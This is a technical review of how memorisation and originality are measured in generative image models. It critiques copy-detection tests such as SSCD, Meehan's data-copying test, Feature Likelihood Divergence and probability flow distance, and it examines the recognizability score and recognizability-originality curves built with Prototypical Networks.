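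Training images can also be more crowded in some regions than in others. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measures crowding around each training image by averaging the distances to its nearest 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 neighbours, then relates it to how often 4,000 generated samples are copies. The copy test itself could produce part of any such relation. Where training images are sparse, the second-nearest is far away, so a sample at a given distance from its source gets a lower ratio of nearest to second-nearest distance than it would in a crowded region.

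When the data are discrete, copies can be detected by counting matching values. *A Minimal Masked Diffusion Language Model as an Associative Memory* (2026) treats each CIFAR-10 image as a sequence of 3,072 values, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and calls a sample memorised if enough of its values match those of some training image. This rule can miss near-copies, because making a copy one brightness level lighter changes nearly every value but barely changes its pixel distance from the original. In that experiment, the number of copies rose as the training set shrank under both the counting rule and the ratio test.

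### Copy-detection features and the memorised fraction

Pixel distance fails when a model shifts, crops or recolours a training image. Many researchers now use SSCD (Self-Supervised Copy Detection), a network whose features are meant to stay close when one image is an altered copy of another. For each sample they take the highest cosine similarity to any training image,

$$C(x) = \max_{y \in T}\, \text{SSCD}(x, y)$$

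and the memorised fraction is the share of samples for which $C(x)$ passes a cut-off.

The share of samples counted as memorised can depend heavily on the cut-off. In *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026) generated 25,000 images from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. To encourage copying, they added 50 extra copies of each of 100 photographs to the training set. They called a sample memorised if it scored above 0.9 and new if it scored below 0.5. They found 2,881 memorised samples, 5,104 new ones and 17,015 in between. The memorised share is 11.5% with a cut-off of 0.9, and would be about 80% with a cut-off of 0.5. Most of the in-between images are probably ordinary pictures that resemble some training photograph, since 32-by-32-pixel images of cars and horses tend to look alike. Running unseen photographs through the same test would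 show how many of them fall in this range.

The collection that researchers search matters as much as the cut-off. Text-to-image models learn from far more images than most researchers can compare, so *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* uses 500 prompts known to trigger copying in Stable Diffusion. It compares 2,000 generated images with the 500 training images linked to those prompts. This is a reasonable test of whether a remedy works on known cases, but it cannot detect copies of other training images.

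*Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), a study of copyright, has the same limit. It compares 2,500 images from each of two models with 2,500 human works, using a cut-off that should flag about 25 images per model if there is no copying. Two of its similarity measures flagged none from Stable Diffusion and seven from Latent Diffusion, and on inspection all seven were similar only in style. This is good evidence that the models did not often copy those 2,500 works, but only weak evidence about the rest of their training data.

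The choice of features determines what counts as a copy. SSCD suits exact and near-exact reproduction, while DINO also places pictures close together when they share content. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) compares ways to stop Stable Diffusion from copying and reaches the same conclusions with both. That is reassuring for comparing remedies, but the two could still disagree about how many images a single model has copied, or about a particular image. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues tried several alternatives to pixel distance, including CLIP features, and found that none identified memorised images reliably.

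### Unseen data as a baseline

A better way to choose a cut-off is to measure how close held-out real images, which the model has never seen, come to the training set. If the model has learned the true distribution, its samples should be about as close. Samples that are systematically closer are a sign of copying.

In *Generative Modeling via Drifting*, samples from an image generator trained on ImageNet had an average CLIP similarity of 0.850 to the nearest training image, compared with 0.890 for unseen photographs. The paper's conclusion that the model is firmly in the non-memorising regime is too strong, because the average could be this low even if some samples were copies. If 5% were exact copies with a similarity of 1 and the others averaged 0.842, the overall average would still be 0.850. Samples with visible defects would also lower the average.

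Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, turned the comparison into a statistical test. It uses the training set, $n$ unseen real images and $m$ generated ones. For every unseen image they compute the distance $A$ to the nearest training image, and for every generated image the corresponding distance $B$. They then count how many of the $mn$ possible pairs have $B > A$. Call this count $U$. For a perfect model about half the pairs should qualify. The test converts the count to a z-score:

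$$Z_U = \frac{U - mn/2}{\sqrt{mn(m+n+1)/12}}$$

A strongly negative value means copying, and a strongly positive one means the samples are too far from the training data, which usually means poor quality.

Suppose the generated image is further from the training data in 45% of pairs. With 100 images of each kind, $Z_U$ is −1.22, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 of each, it is −3.87, which is very unlikely to be chance. The model's tendency to copy is the same in both cases, so $Z_U$ values from different papers can't be compared unless the sample sizes match.

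Another problem is that a model may copy in one region and draw badly in another, so that the two cancel. Meehan and colleagues divide the feature space into cells with k-means, a standard clustering method, run the test in each cell $\pi$, and average:

$$C_T = \frac{\sum_\pi P_n(\pi)\, Z_U(\pi)}{\sum_\pi P_n(\pi)}$$

where $P_n(\pi)$ is the share of unseen images that fall in the cell, and cells with too few generated images are left out. In one of their experiments on handwritten digits, a model had $Z_U = -8.54$ in one cell and $+3.30$ in another, so they could point to where it was copying. The average can still conceal this. If the copied cell held 10% of the unseen images and every other cell scored +3.30, $C_T$ would be +2.1, on the poor-quality side. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) adds that a model might copy in regions whose shape k-means would never find.

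The test also needs plenty of unseen data. When Meehan and colleagues applied it to three ImageNet classes, they had 50 unseen images per class, enough for only three cells. The model was BigGAN, a GAN with a setting that discards unusual random inputs to produce cleaner, more typical images. $C_T$ stayed well below zero until they had almost switched this setting off, which they took as evidence that the samples were too close to the training images. But typical images should be closer to the training set than unseen real images are, whether or not the model copies, because the real images include unusual ones.

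### Authenticity and Feature Likelihood Divergence

*How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues, 2021) proposed three scores for each set of samples, with α-precision measuring fidelity, β-recall measuring diversity, and authenticity measuring novelty. According to *TVineSynth* (2025), which uses all three to evaluate synthetic tabular data, a sample's authenticity comes from a likelihood ratio test that compares how well the sample fits being a noisy copy with how well it fits being new. The authenticity of the whole set is the average of these results, usually reported as a percentage.

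Feature Likelihood Divergence, or FLD, combines novelty, fidelity and diversity in one number. Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Likelihood Divergence*, compute it in four steps:

1. They convert all images to features $\varphi$, usually with DINOv2, a later version of DINO.
2. They centre a Gaussian cloud on each of the $m$ generated samples. Averaging the clouds gives a probability density over the whole feature space.
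3. They choose the width $\sigma_j$ of each cloud to make the training images as probable as possible.
4. They measure how probable the unseen test images are under the resulting density.

The third step penalises copying. If a sample sits almost on top of a training image, the best width for its cloud is close to zero, because a narrow spike gives that image an enormous density. The spike covers none of the test images, so each copy wastes a cloud and the test images become less probable. The score is

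$$\text{FLD} = -\frac{100}{d}\log p_{\hat\sigma}(D_{\text{test}} \mid D_{\text{gen}}) - C$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $C$ is a constant that makes a perfect generator score zero. Lower is better. To isolate copying, they compute the score once with the training images in place of the test images and subtract the ordinary score. A negative difference, which they call the generalization gap, means that the samples fit the training images better than unseen ones. Very narrow clouds also identify individual copies.

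They compared the tests by gradually replacing good samples from PFGM++, a close relative of diffusion models, with altered copies of CIFAR-10 training images. The gap detected the copying for every type of alteration tested, though less clearly for large ones. $C_T$ failed on the largest alterations and reacted only when a substantial share of the samples were copies. Authenticity moved in the right direction but never classed a set as overfit.

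The tests disagree on real models. For 23 of these, Jiralerspong and colleagues report all three measures, and the gap is negative for 20 while $C_T$ is positive for all 23. So one measure suggests that nearly every model leans towards its training set, and the other that none does. Four of them show the pattern:

| Model | Training data | FLD gap | $C_T$ | Authentic samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
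| BigGAN-Deep | CIFAR-10 | −0.05 | 55.70 | 88% |
| PFGM++ | CIFAR-10 | −0.35 | 32.79 | 84% |
| RQ-Transformer | ImageNet | −0.53 | 125.48 | 86% |
| DiT-XL-2 | ImageNet | −0.99 | 22.57 | 66% |

Within each dataset, though, the three measures agree on which of the two models is closer to its training data, and that model also produces the better images.

### Testing the tests

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) showed in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* that better images and more copying are hard to separate. They collected 100,000 images from each of 41 models and searched for copies directly, using the calibrated pixel distance and checking the results. On CIFAR-10 they found exact copies from most models. On ImageNet and two other large datasets they found no conclusive case of pixel-level copying, though they found looser reproductions, with the same content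 but different pixels, in under 0.5% of the images from DiT-XL-2.

The authenticity score would class about a third of DiT-XL-2's images as copies, at least 60 times the share found by the direct search. Both results concern the same model, because Jiralerspong and colleagues used samples supplied by Stein's group. The two methods have different standards for what counts as a copy, but such a large gap is hard to explain by that alone.

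Stein and colleagues then checked $C_T$, authenticity and an FLD-based measure against the copies they had found on CIFAR-10. All three had responded in a controlled experiment where every sample became steadily more like a training image. On real models, authenticity and the FLD-based measure did not track the number of copies. $C_T$ usually moved in the right direction, so they ran a further check. They replaced the training set with test images that the models had never seen and therefore could not have copied. $C_T$ and authenticity barely changed. (They could not run this check on the FLD-based measure.)

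$C_T$ and authenticity mostly respond to something other than copying. Stein and colleagues suggest that $C_T$ responds mainly to a model generating only typical images, and authenticity mainly to image quality. This undermines the BigGAN result, because the setting used there produced typical images. The evidence against FLD is weaker, because Stein and colleagues tested the percentage of overfit clouds from an earlier version of the method, not the generalization gap.

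They advise searching for copies with the calibrated distance, although this takes a lot of labour and tuning. Kriplani, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *SolidMark*, also report that existing measures have biases that depend on the dataset and do not reliably show whether a model has memorised a given image. They propose a score for each training image instead.

### Structural memorisation

Stein's substitution suggests a simple fix, which is to measure similarity to the training set and to unseen data in the same way and keep only the difference. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026) do this for diffusion models in *Beyond Sample Copying*. They find what they call structural memorisation, meaning that a model treats training images differently from unseen ones even if it never outputs a copy.

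They measure it first in the denoising task itself. They add noise of strength $\sigma$ to training and validation images, let the model recover the originals, and compare the average squared errors $L$:

$$G = \frac{L_{\text{val}}}{L_{\text{train}}} - 1$$

If the error is 0.10 on training images and 0.12 on validation images, $G$ is 0.2. The gap was widest at intermediate noise levels. With heavy noise, the model's best prediction is a blur of the whole dataset, which is equally wrong for both groups. With light noise, the original is still visible, so memorization helps little. In between, a model that has memorized the training images has lower error on them.

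They then look at sampling, where there is no correct answer to compare with. At each step the model makes a guess at the finished image, and they average the DINOv2 similarity between that guess and its 20 nearest images of the same class. Writing $S(Q, D)$ for this average over a set of guesses $Q$ and a reference set $D$, the relative train-affinity is

$$B(Q) = S(Q, D_{\text{train}}) - S(Q, D_{\text{val}})$$

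For a model trained on ImageNet, the affinity was positive and grew with longer training. Similarity to the validation images did not fall, so the images kept improving by the usual standard while moving closer to the training set. A nearest-neighbour test with a cut-off would miss this bias, which can exist without any single image being a copy. However, such a bias can be small, and its measured size may depend on how one builds the two reference sets. Kaiser and Kollmann acknowledge this limitation and leave open how the affinity relates to copied images or leaked private data.

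In a further experiment, a model was retrained on CIFAR-10 with the images divided into more and more classes, and the gap $G$ widened as the classes became narrower. A one-shot diffusion model is conditioned on a single drawing, which is about as narrow as a condition can be, so it may be more prone to this bias than its originality scores suggest.

### Probability flow distance

All the nearest-neighbour measures treat pure noise as novel. *Understanding Generalization in Diffusion Distillation via Probability Flow Distance* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by measuring a model's distance from both the true distribution and its training set.

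Their measure relies on a way of sampling from a diffusion model without adding fresh randomness along the way, so that each starting noise $x_T$ leads to exactly one image. Write $\Phi_p(x_T)$ for the image that distribution $p$ assigns to it. Two distributions that are alike should turn the same noise into nearly the same image, so the probability flow distance compares the images pair by pair:

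$$\text{PFD}(p, q) = \left(\mathbb{E}_{x_T}\left\|\Psi(\Phi_p(x_T)) - \Psi(\Phi_q(x_T))\right\|^2\right)^{1/2}$$

Here $\Psi$ converts an image to features, using SSCD in the main experiments. The distance from the model to the true distribution is the generalisation error, and the distance from the model to the training set is the memorisation error. A model that copies its training data has a memorisation error near zero and a large generalisation error. Both errors are large for a model that outputs noise. A good model has a small generalisation error and a clearly larger memorisation error.

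The memorisation error is easy to compute exactly, because a formula gives the image that a perfect copier of the training set would produce from each noise sample. The generalisation error requires the true distribution, which is unknown for photographs. Zhang and colleagues therefore use one trained model, the teacher, in place of the true distribution. They train a second model on between 64 and 65,536 of the teacher's images and compare the two models on the same 10,000 noise samples. In this setting, the generalisation error fell steadily as the second model saw more images, while FID and the other measures they tried did not consistently reflect the change.

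The method is therefore good for controlled studies but can't certify a model trained on real photographs. The teacher's own flaws count as truth in the experiment. The measure also needs a deterministic path from noise to image under a shared noise schedule, so it doesn't apply directly to GANs.

### Detecting a copy before it is finished

The tests so far examine finished images, but Jing and colleagues try to recognise a copy while the diffusion model is still removing noise, which would leave time to steer the sampler away from it. At each of 18 steps, they record one number from the network, such as a measure of how unevenly its internal channels respond. A small second network uses the numbers recorded so far to estimate the probability that the finished image will be a copy, and the method flags the image if the estimate passes a threshold.

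Checking a run at 18 steps gives 18 chances of a false alarm, so a threshold that is safe for one step is too low for the whole run. The method takes the highest estimate from each of 383 runs that ended in clearly new images and sets the threshold at the 365th smallest of these maxima. A new run of the same kind then has at most a 19 in 384 chance, just under 5%, of ever exceeding the threshold. This guarantee assumes only that the new run comes from the same source as the 383, so it holds for any distribution of scores.

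In the experiment, this method caught 99.6% of copies, with false alarms on 5.0% of new images. A simpler method, which divides the 5% false-alarm allowance equally among the 18 steps, caught 99.4% with 1.7% false alarms. But it raised the alarm later, at an average noise level of 4.9 compared with 7.7 for the first method. Sampling starts at a noise level of 80 and ends near zero.

"Valid" in the title refers only to the false-alarm rate, and only for images that SSCD scores below 0.5. Jing and colleagues dropped the 17,015 images in the middle band, more than two thirds of the total, and claim no guarantee for them. The detector has learned to separate extremes, so a user who ran it on all the model's output would mostly be applying it to kinds of images it had never been tested on.

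### Originality without the training data

All of these tests need at least a sample of the training data, which companies often keep private. *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (Haviv, Sarfaty and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring originality from the model alone, on the idea that a text-to-image model needs a longer description for an unusual image than for a familiar one.

One originality score uses textual inversion, a method that leaves the model unchanged and searches for invented words that make it reproduce a given picture. Researchers run the search with one word, then with several, generate 20 images each time, and measure how close these come to the original. The score is the number of words needed for a good reconstruction, which is one for Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The researchers also check that the invented words work in new prompts, so that a long string of them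 cannot succeed just by encoding the picture pixel by pixel.

The number of words a model needs to reproduce an image measures how familiar the image is to that model, which overlaps only partly with copying. A new but ordinary picture of a house would need few words and score as unoriginal, although it copies nothing. That may be the right result for copyright, which protects only the original parts of a work. The score also depends on the model. An image that takes five words to reproduce with one model might take only one with another that was trained on many similar pictures. By contrast, the distance between a sample and a training image is the same whichever model generated the sample.

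## The recognizability score and the classifier behind it

Distance alone doesn't distinguish an inventive variation from a meaningless scribble. Recognizability is meant to separate the two, but the score depends heavily on the classifier that assigns samples to categories.

Boutin and colleagues trained their classifier to match a drawing to one of several exemplars, so that it could classify characters it had not been trained on. An ordinary classifier has one output for each category in its training set. If trained on their 1,473 Omniglot characters, it would have no output for a test character and could only name the training character that looks most like it. Adding outputs would require labelled drawings of the new characters, and an ordinary classifier with nearly the same network overfitted even with 18 drawings of each. The matching network's error on unseen characters did not climb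 in the same way during training.

### The Prototypical Network

This kind of classifier is called a Prototypical Network, and Snell, Swersky and Zemel introduced it in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017). It turns one exemplar of each candidate category into a list of numbers, does the same with the sample, and assigns the sample to the category whose exemplar is nearest. With $f$ for the network, $v$ for the sample and $e_k$ for the exemplar of category $k$, the probability of each category is

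$$p(k \mid v) = \frac{\exp\left(-\|f(v) - f(e_k)\|^2\right)}{\sum_{j} \exp\left(-\|f(v) - f(e_j)\|^2\right)}$$

If a category has several exemplars, the network averages their lists into a "prototype", which gives the network its name. If it has only one, that exemplar's list is the prototype. The network can handle a new category without further training if it is given an exemplar.

Recognizability ignores the probabilities and counts correct assignments. For $M$ samples, where sample $i$ is meant to belong to category $k_i$, it is

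$$R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\!\left[k_i = \arg\min_k \|f(v_i) - f(e_k)\|\right]$$

Here is an example with two features and three categories, whose exemplars are at (0, 0) for A, (3, 0) for B and (0, 2) for C. A model has drawn three samples, all meant to be A:

| Sample | Position | Squared distance to A, B, C | Probability of A | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close variation | (1, 0.5) | 1.25, 4.25, 3.25 | 84% | A |
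| Variation that resembles C | (1, 1.5) | 3.25, 6.25, 1.25 | 12% | C |
| Scribble | (−10, −10) | 200, 269, 244 | over 99.99% | A |

The recognizability is two out of three, or 67%, and one of the two successes is a scribble.

Training uses the same formula. At each step, Boutin's group picks 60 training characters at random, with one exemplar and one other drawing of each, and adjusts the network to raise the probability of the correct match. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 0.17 for the close variation above and 2.13 for the one that resembles C. The test uses only 20 characters at a time. Snell and colleagues found that training with more categories than the test uses improves accuracy, and they suggest that the harder task forces the network to make finer distinctions. They also found that squared Euclidean distance works much better than cosine distance.

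After training, the network matched 96.55% of human drawings of unseen Omniglot characters to the right exemplar. A model whose samples reach 98% may just stay closer to the exemplar than people do, rather than draw better. An exact copy is always matched correctly because its distance from the exemplar is zero.

For QuickDraw-FS, Boutin and colleagues used a classifier with 11.6 million weights instead of about 292,000. They also flipped, rotated, shifted and resized the training drawings, but applied the same change to every drawing of a category, so upside-down clocks become an extra category with an upside-down exemplar. A sample that shows the exemplar lying on its side may therefore lose recognizability, because the classifier isn't trained to match a rotated drawing with an upright one. SimCLR, by contrast, learns to place a drawing near altered copies of itself.

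### How the candidates change the score

The test is "1-shot, 20-way", meaning the classifier gets one exemplar from each of 20 categories and must choose among them. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time. Adding categories makes the test harder because the sample has more chances to land nearer to a wrong exemplar. Snell and colleagues report 98.8% accuracy on Omniglot with five categories and 96.0% with 20, so the error rate more than triples, from 1.2% to 4.0%.

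The score also depends on how similar the candidates are. In the example above, if C were not among the candidates, the classifier would give A a probability of 95% for the variation that resembles C. The same drawing would then count as a success instead of a failure.

Omniglot has a harder version of the test in which all 20 characters come from one alphabet. *The Omniglot challenge* describes mixing alphabets as the easier task. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) lists 86.3% for a Prototypical Network on the single-alphabet version, almost ten points below the figure from Snell and colleagues. Some of the gap probably comes from training, since Snell and colleagues added rotated copies of the characters as extra categories.

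Boutin's split makes the test easier. It holds out three characters per alphabet, so only two of the other 149 test characters come from the same alphabet as the one being tested. If the 19 competitors are chosen at random from the test characters, about three tests in four include no other character from that alphabet. A recognizability of 97% therefore means that the classifier can usually tell the sample from 19 mostly unrelated characters. The score could be much lower if the competitors were characters that a reader of the alphabet might confuse with the one being tested.

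On photographs, the network of Snell and colleagues was right only 49.4% of the time when given one exemplar and five candidates. A classifier that weak would be useless for evaluating a generator, because most of the errors would be the classifier's. Newer networks do much better, but one would need to know a network's accuracy on real images of the same categories before using it to evaluate a generator.

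### The check against a second classifier

In 2022, Boutin and colleagues tested whether the choice of classifier mattered by comparing the Prototypical Network with MAML (Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning). MAML learns starting weights from which a network can adapt to new categories in a few steps of ordinary training, rather than comparing distances as the Prototypical Network does. In this test, the network took ten steps on the 20 exemplars and then chose between 20 outputs.

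The researchers gave both classifiers the same series of tasks and ranked the characters by how often each classifier got them right. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.62. The correlation between the raw outputs was −0.60, negative because the Prototypical Network's outputs are distances, where smaller means more probable. (The paper's supplement gives 0.60 and −0.62 instead, which makes no practical difference.) The researchers concluded that the recognizability score is robust to the choice of classifier.

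That conclusion is too strong. A correlation of 0.62 shows that the same characters tend to be hard for the classifiers, which would be very unlikely if they were responding to unrelated things. But by the approximation used earlier for originality, the classifiers would order about 3,000 of the 11,175 pairs of characters differently.

The correlation may understate how well the two classifiers agree, because when most characters are near 100%, a few chance errors can move one a long way up or down the ranking. It may also make the score look more trustworthy than it is, because the classifiers share nearly all their layers and learned from the same dataset, so they could make the same mistakes. A single correlation can't rule out either possibility.

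The check also ranked characters, whereas researchers use the score mainly to rank models. Two classifiers could disagree about many characters and still put ten models in the same order, because errors on single characters average out. They could also agree about characters but rank the models differently, if one were more sensitive to the defects of a particular model. A better check would score all the models with both classifiers and compare the two rankings.

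### What a correct label leaves out

The most obvious problem is that the classifier can be confident about a sample that is far from every exemplar. The scribble in the example is about 14 units from A, further than any two exemplars are from each other, yet its probability of being A is almost exactly 1. The formula uses only differences between squared distances, which can grow as a sample moves away from all the exemplars. The classifier also gives every sample one of the 20 labels, because it has no "none of these" option. A shapeless sample that doesn't lean towards any category would be classified correctly about one time in 20, but if a model's failures tend to keep some trace of the exemplar, such as its overall size or position, many more could count as recognizable.

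A maximum distance would fix this by rejecting any sample further from its exemplar than, say, 99% of human drawings are from theirs. It would also reject some good but unusually original drawings, so the cut-off would need checking with people.

The classifier can also be right for the wrong reason. If the only round shape among the 20 exemplars is a clock, the classifier may label any circle a clock, even one without hands or numbers. Classifiers of photographs are known to rely on texture where people rely on shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, by Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues including Boutin and Serre (2026), tests whether the training objective is partly responsible. It compares people with 11 versions of one network, ranging from a pure classifier through mixtures to a pure model of what images look like. The six benchmarks include judging which of two distorted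 images is closer to an original and naming objects whose shape and texture conflict. On all six, a mixture matched people best.

The Prototypical Network learns only to tell categories apart, so it is probably not the closest match to human vision either. The evidence is indirect, though, because the six benchmarks used photographs and computer-generated images, not sketches, and none tested classification from one exemplar.

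Scores near 100% are also hard to interpret. On QuickDraw-FS, Boutin and colleagues report that the few-shot diffusion model reached about 100%, and that a diffusion model with a guidance scale of 2 stayed between 97% and 100% at every level of originality. A model at 98% makes twice as many errors as one at 99%, but the two points almost touch on a plot that starts at 60%. Using 100 candidates instead of 20, or choosing candidates that are similar to each other, would spread out the best models' scores.

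### Known classes, confidence and human raters

When a model generates samples of categories from its own training set, such as the thousand classes of ImageNet, an ordinary supervised classifier can check them. The classifier has been trained on many examples of each class, so its output doesn't depend on one exemplar. It still needs to be checked against human judgments. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe, and three existing classifiers agreed with their joint labels 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the time. The first was not much better than random guessing, which would agree about half the time.

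A fixed classifier can also become outdated as generators improve. *EPIC* (2026) describes this for GenEval, an automatic test of whether images match their text prompts. A newer model accepted some images that GenEval's evaluator had marked as failures, including pictures with the right number of objects.

Another option is to average the classifier's confidence instead of scoring each sample as right or wrong. This would distinguish a model whose samples are barely closer to the right exemplar from one whose samples are clearly closer, even if both score 100%. But it would make the scribble problem worse, because the scribble gets a higher probability (over 99.99%) than the close variation (84%).

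The most direct alternative is to ask people. In *PainterBench*, Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026) had AI agents turn a fragment of a shape into an original drawing, and paid crowdworkers to rate the results and 300 human drawings. One question was whether the drawing showed a recognizable object or scene, on a scale from 1 to 5. Single raters agreed only moderately (0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so they collected 12 ratings per drawing and report a reliability of 0.80 for the averages.

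This question differs from the classifier's task. If a model receives a cat as its exemplar and draws an excellent dog, the raters would call the drawing recognizable, but the classifier should not match it to the cat. To give people the same task as the classifier, one would show them the drawing with 20 exemplars and ask which one it matches.

Human judges also differ in strictness. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), two people checked generated images and disagreed about 46 in one round, and the same person was stricter in 44 of those cases. If each had judged a different model, the model with the lenient judge would have looked better.

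The cost of human ratings is less of an obstacle than it used to be, at least for small comparisons. The *PainterBench* raters took a median of 3 minutes 21 seconds to rate a batch of 30 drawings and were paid $13.50 an hour, so having 12 raters answer two questions about each drawing cost about 30 cents a drawing. But Boutin's group trained 1,212 models on QuickDraw-FS, and at that rate, rating 100 drawings from each would cost about $36,000. An automatic score is the only practical choice for a search over that many models.

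### How well automatic judges agree with people

No study seems to have compared the Prototypical Network's classifications of generated sketches with people's. Recent work on other automatic judges suggests what to expect, but the results vary a lot with the task.

The best results come from narrow questions. *GenOlympiad* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, to answer questions about generated images. On 365 questions, each answered by three people, the automatic pass-or-fail verdicts matched the majority 95.3% of the time. On 117 questions that required finding specific evidence in the image, the model's answers matched people's only 68.4% of the time when it was simply asked, so the 95.3% agreement depends on the procedure used with the model as well as on the model.

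Sketches are harder for models to recognize. In *How LLMs See Creativity* (2026), models named the object in a drawing correctly or partly correctly in 65.1% of attempts, excluding drawings that people could not identify either. *Constructing a Norm for Children's Scientific Drawing* (2025) found that a model and 45 adults gave roughly consistent judgements 85.19% of the time, but this is a rough estimate from only 27 drawings. Both tasks require a name from an open-ended list, which is harder than choosing among 20 exemplars, so the Prototypical Network's agreement with people could be higher than either figure.

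*How LLMs See Creativity* also reports that the models' creativity ratings correlated with people's at 0.43 when the models had partly identified the object and at 0.45 when they had declined to name it. Agreement with human ratings therefore doesn't show that a judge has recognised the drawing.

### Does a shared critic make the comparison fair?

Boutin and colleagues answer doubts about how well their critic networks match human perception by pointing out that the same networks score people and models. This partly resolves the doubts, because a gap between people and models can't come from scoring them with different classifiers. Errors that affect both equally also do little to distort the comparison. Suppose that people can read 95% of human drawings and 90% of a model's, and that the classifier recognises 98% of the readable drawings from either source and none of the others. The scores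 are then 93.1% and 88.2%, which are slightly too low, but the order is right and the gap is almost the same.

Now suppose that the classifier recognises 90% of the readable human drawings and 98% of the model's. The scores become 85.5% and 88.2%, so the model scores higher than people although its drawings are harder to read. Using the same classifier for both sources prevents this only if its error rate is the same for both, which has to be measured.

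There are reasons to expect a difference in either direction. Like SimCLR, the classifier learned only from human drawings, so a model's stray marks could confuse it. But it gives higher scores to drawings closer to the exemplar, which favours a model that makes close variations over a person who draws the same object in an unusual way. Some of the 2024 models were also trained with a prototype-based loss like the classifier's, which could raise their recognizability scores more than it improves their drawings.

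*PainterBench* shows that a shared critic can work differently on people's drawings and machines' drawings. AuDrA, an automatic creativity scorer, was trained on human drawings. Its scores had a rank correlation with the amount of ink of 0.69 for human drawings and 0.86 for the agents' drawings, so it was largely rewarding the agents for filling the page. It gave its highest average to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which used more than three times as much ink as people did. Human raters put Claude Opus 5 eighth out of 14 and ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first. The reply about shared critics would therefore have been wrong for AuDrA, although AuDrA scores creativity, not recognizability, so the size of the distortion may not carry over to the Prototypical Network.

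*DefaultShift* (2026) shows how to test for such a bias. It compares an automatic evaluator with human labels separately for each source of images, here a standard image generator and two faster versions. The evaluator's accuracy on colour was 93.3% for the standard model and 89.5% and 90.7% for the fast ones. The researchers found no evidence that it was worse on the fast models, but the 3.8-point gap between the standard model and the first fast one has an uncertainty range from −4.6 to 12.0, so the bias could still be larger than many of the differences between generators.

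For the Prototypical Network, the two sources would be human drawings and a model's samples. At an accuracy of around 92%, measuring the difference to within three points would take roughly 630 drawings from each source. Human labelling would cost about $400 at the *PainterBench* rates. If the test found a bias, it might be correctable. When Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender refitted the last stage of their scorer to human ratings of the agents' drawings, its ranking of models left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking.

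## The curve that plots recognizability against originality

Neither score means much alone, so in 2023 Boutin and colleagues plotted recognizability against originality for samples from a single model. Their "generalization curve" shows how quickly the model's drawings become unrecognizable as they differ more from the exemplar.

They build the curve from the 115 test concepts of QuickDraw-FS:

1. The model draws 500 variations of one concept's exemplar.
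2. The SimCLR network gives each drawing an originality score, and the researchers sort the 500 drawings from least to most original.
3. They cut the sorted list into ten bins of 50. Bin 1 has the drawings closest to the exemplar and bin 10 has the furthest.
4. The Prototypical Network tries to match every drawing to its exemplar.
5. They do the same for the other concepts and pool all the bins of the same rank. Each pooled bin has 115 × 50 = 5,750 drawings.
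6. For each pooled bin they compute the average originality and the share of correct matches, which gives ten points on a plot.
7. They draw a smooth line through the points by fitting a polynomial of degree 2:

$$R(c) = a_0 + a_1 c + a_2 c^2$$

Here $c$ is originality, $R$ is recognizability, and least squares picks the three coefficients that bring the line closest to the ten points.

The human curve is computed in the same way, from the 500 human drawings of each concept. Omniglot is too small for this because, with 20 drawings per character, each bin would hold only two. A model could draw 500 versions of an Omniglot character, but there would be no human curve to compare with the model's.

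### What each step hides

The researchers sort the drawings of each concept separately, so a drawing's bin gives its rank within the concept, not its distance from the exemplar. Drawings of some concepts vary far more than drawings of others, so the most original drawings of a simple shape may be less original than the least original drawings of a complicated one.

Suppose there are only two concepts. Drawings of a line have originalities from 0.2 to 0.4, and the classifier recognises all of them. Drawings of an octopus have originalities from 0.8 to 1.0, and the classifier recognises 80% of them at every distance from the exemplar. The pooled bins then have average originalities from 0.5 to 0.7, and each has a recognizability of 90%. The flat curve correctly shows that recognizability doesn't fall with distance from the exemplar for either concept, but all ten of its points lie at originalities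 where neither concept has any drawings.

Sorting within concepts is better than sorting all 1,000 drawings together. If they were sorted together, the first five bins would contain only lines, with 100% recognizability, and the last five only octopuses, with 80%. The curve would fall by 20 points and suggest a trade-off that doesn't exist. But when drawings are sorted within concepts, "recognizability at originality 0.6" is an average over concepts that may be at quite different distances.

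Pooling the concepts also hides how the errors are distributed. A recognizability of 90% could mean that the classifier misses a tenth of the drawings of every concept, or that it misses all the drawings of a tenth of the concepts. This affects how far to trust the number. With 5,750 independent drawings, the standard error at 90% would be about 0.4 percentage points. If each concept were all-or-nothing, there would in effect be only 115 observations, and the standard error would be about 2.8 points. The truth is somewhere in between. The paper's shaded bands show the standard deviation over three runs, which is a different kind of uncertainty, since it leaves out how much the curve would change with other test concepts. (Comparisons between models are safer than single values because all the models draw the same concepts.)

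The polynomial can only bend one way, so if recognizability stayed at 100% up to some distance and then dropped suddenly, the fitted curve would show a gentle slope instead. In practice the fits are close. The reported errors are 0.0000004 for people, 0.000003 for the guided diffusion model, 0.00004 for the plain one and 0.00009 for the few-shot one. If these are mean squared errors, with recognizability as a fraction, the worst fit is typically off by about one percentage point. That is small compared with the gaps between models, but it matters when locating the exact point where two curves cross.

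### Which directions cost recognizability

Boutin and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the two scores inherently trade off, because a classifier draws a boundary around each category and a model whose samples spread widely will put more of them outside it. They had illustrated this in 2022 with a two-dimensional diagram in which an ideal model's samples fill the whole area inside the boundary, a copying model's samples sit on top of the exemplar, and a third model's samples extend past the boundary.

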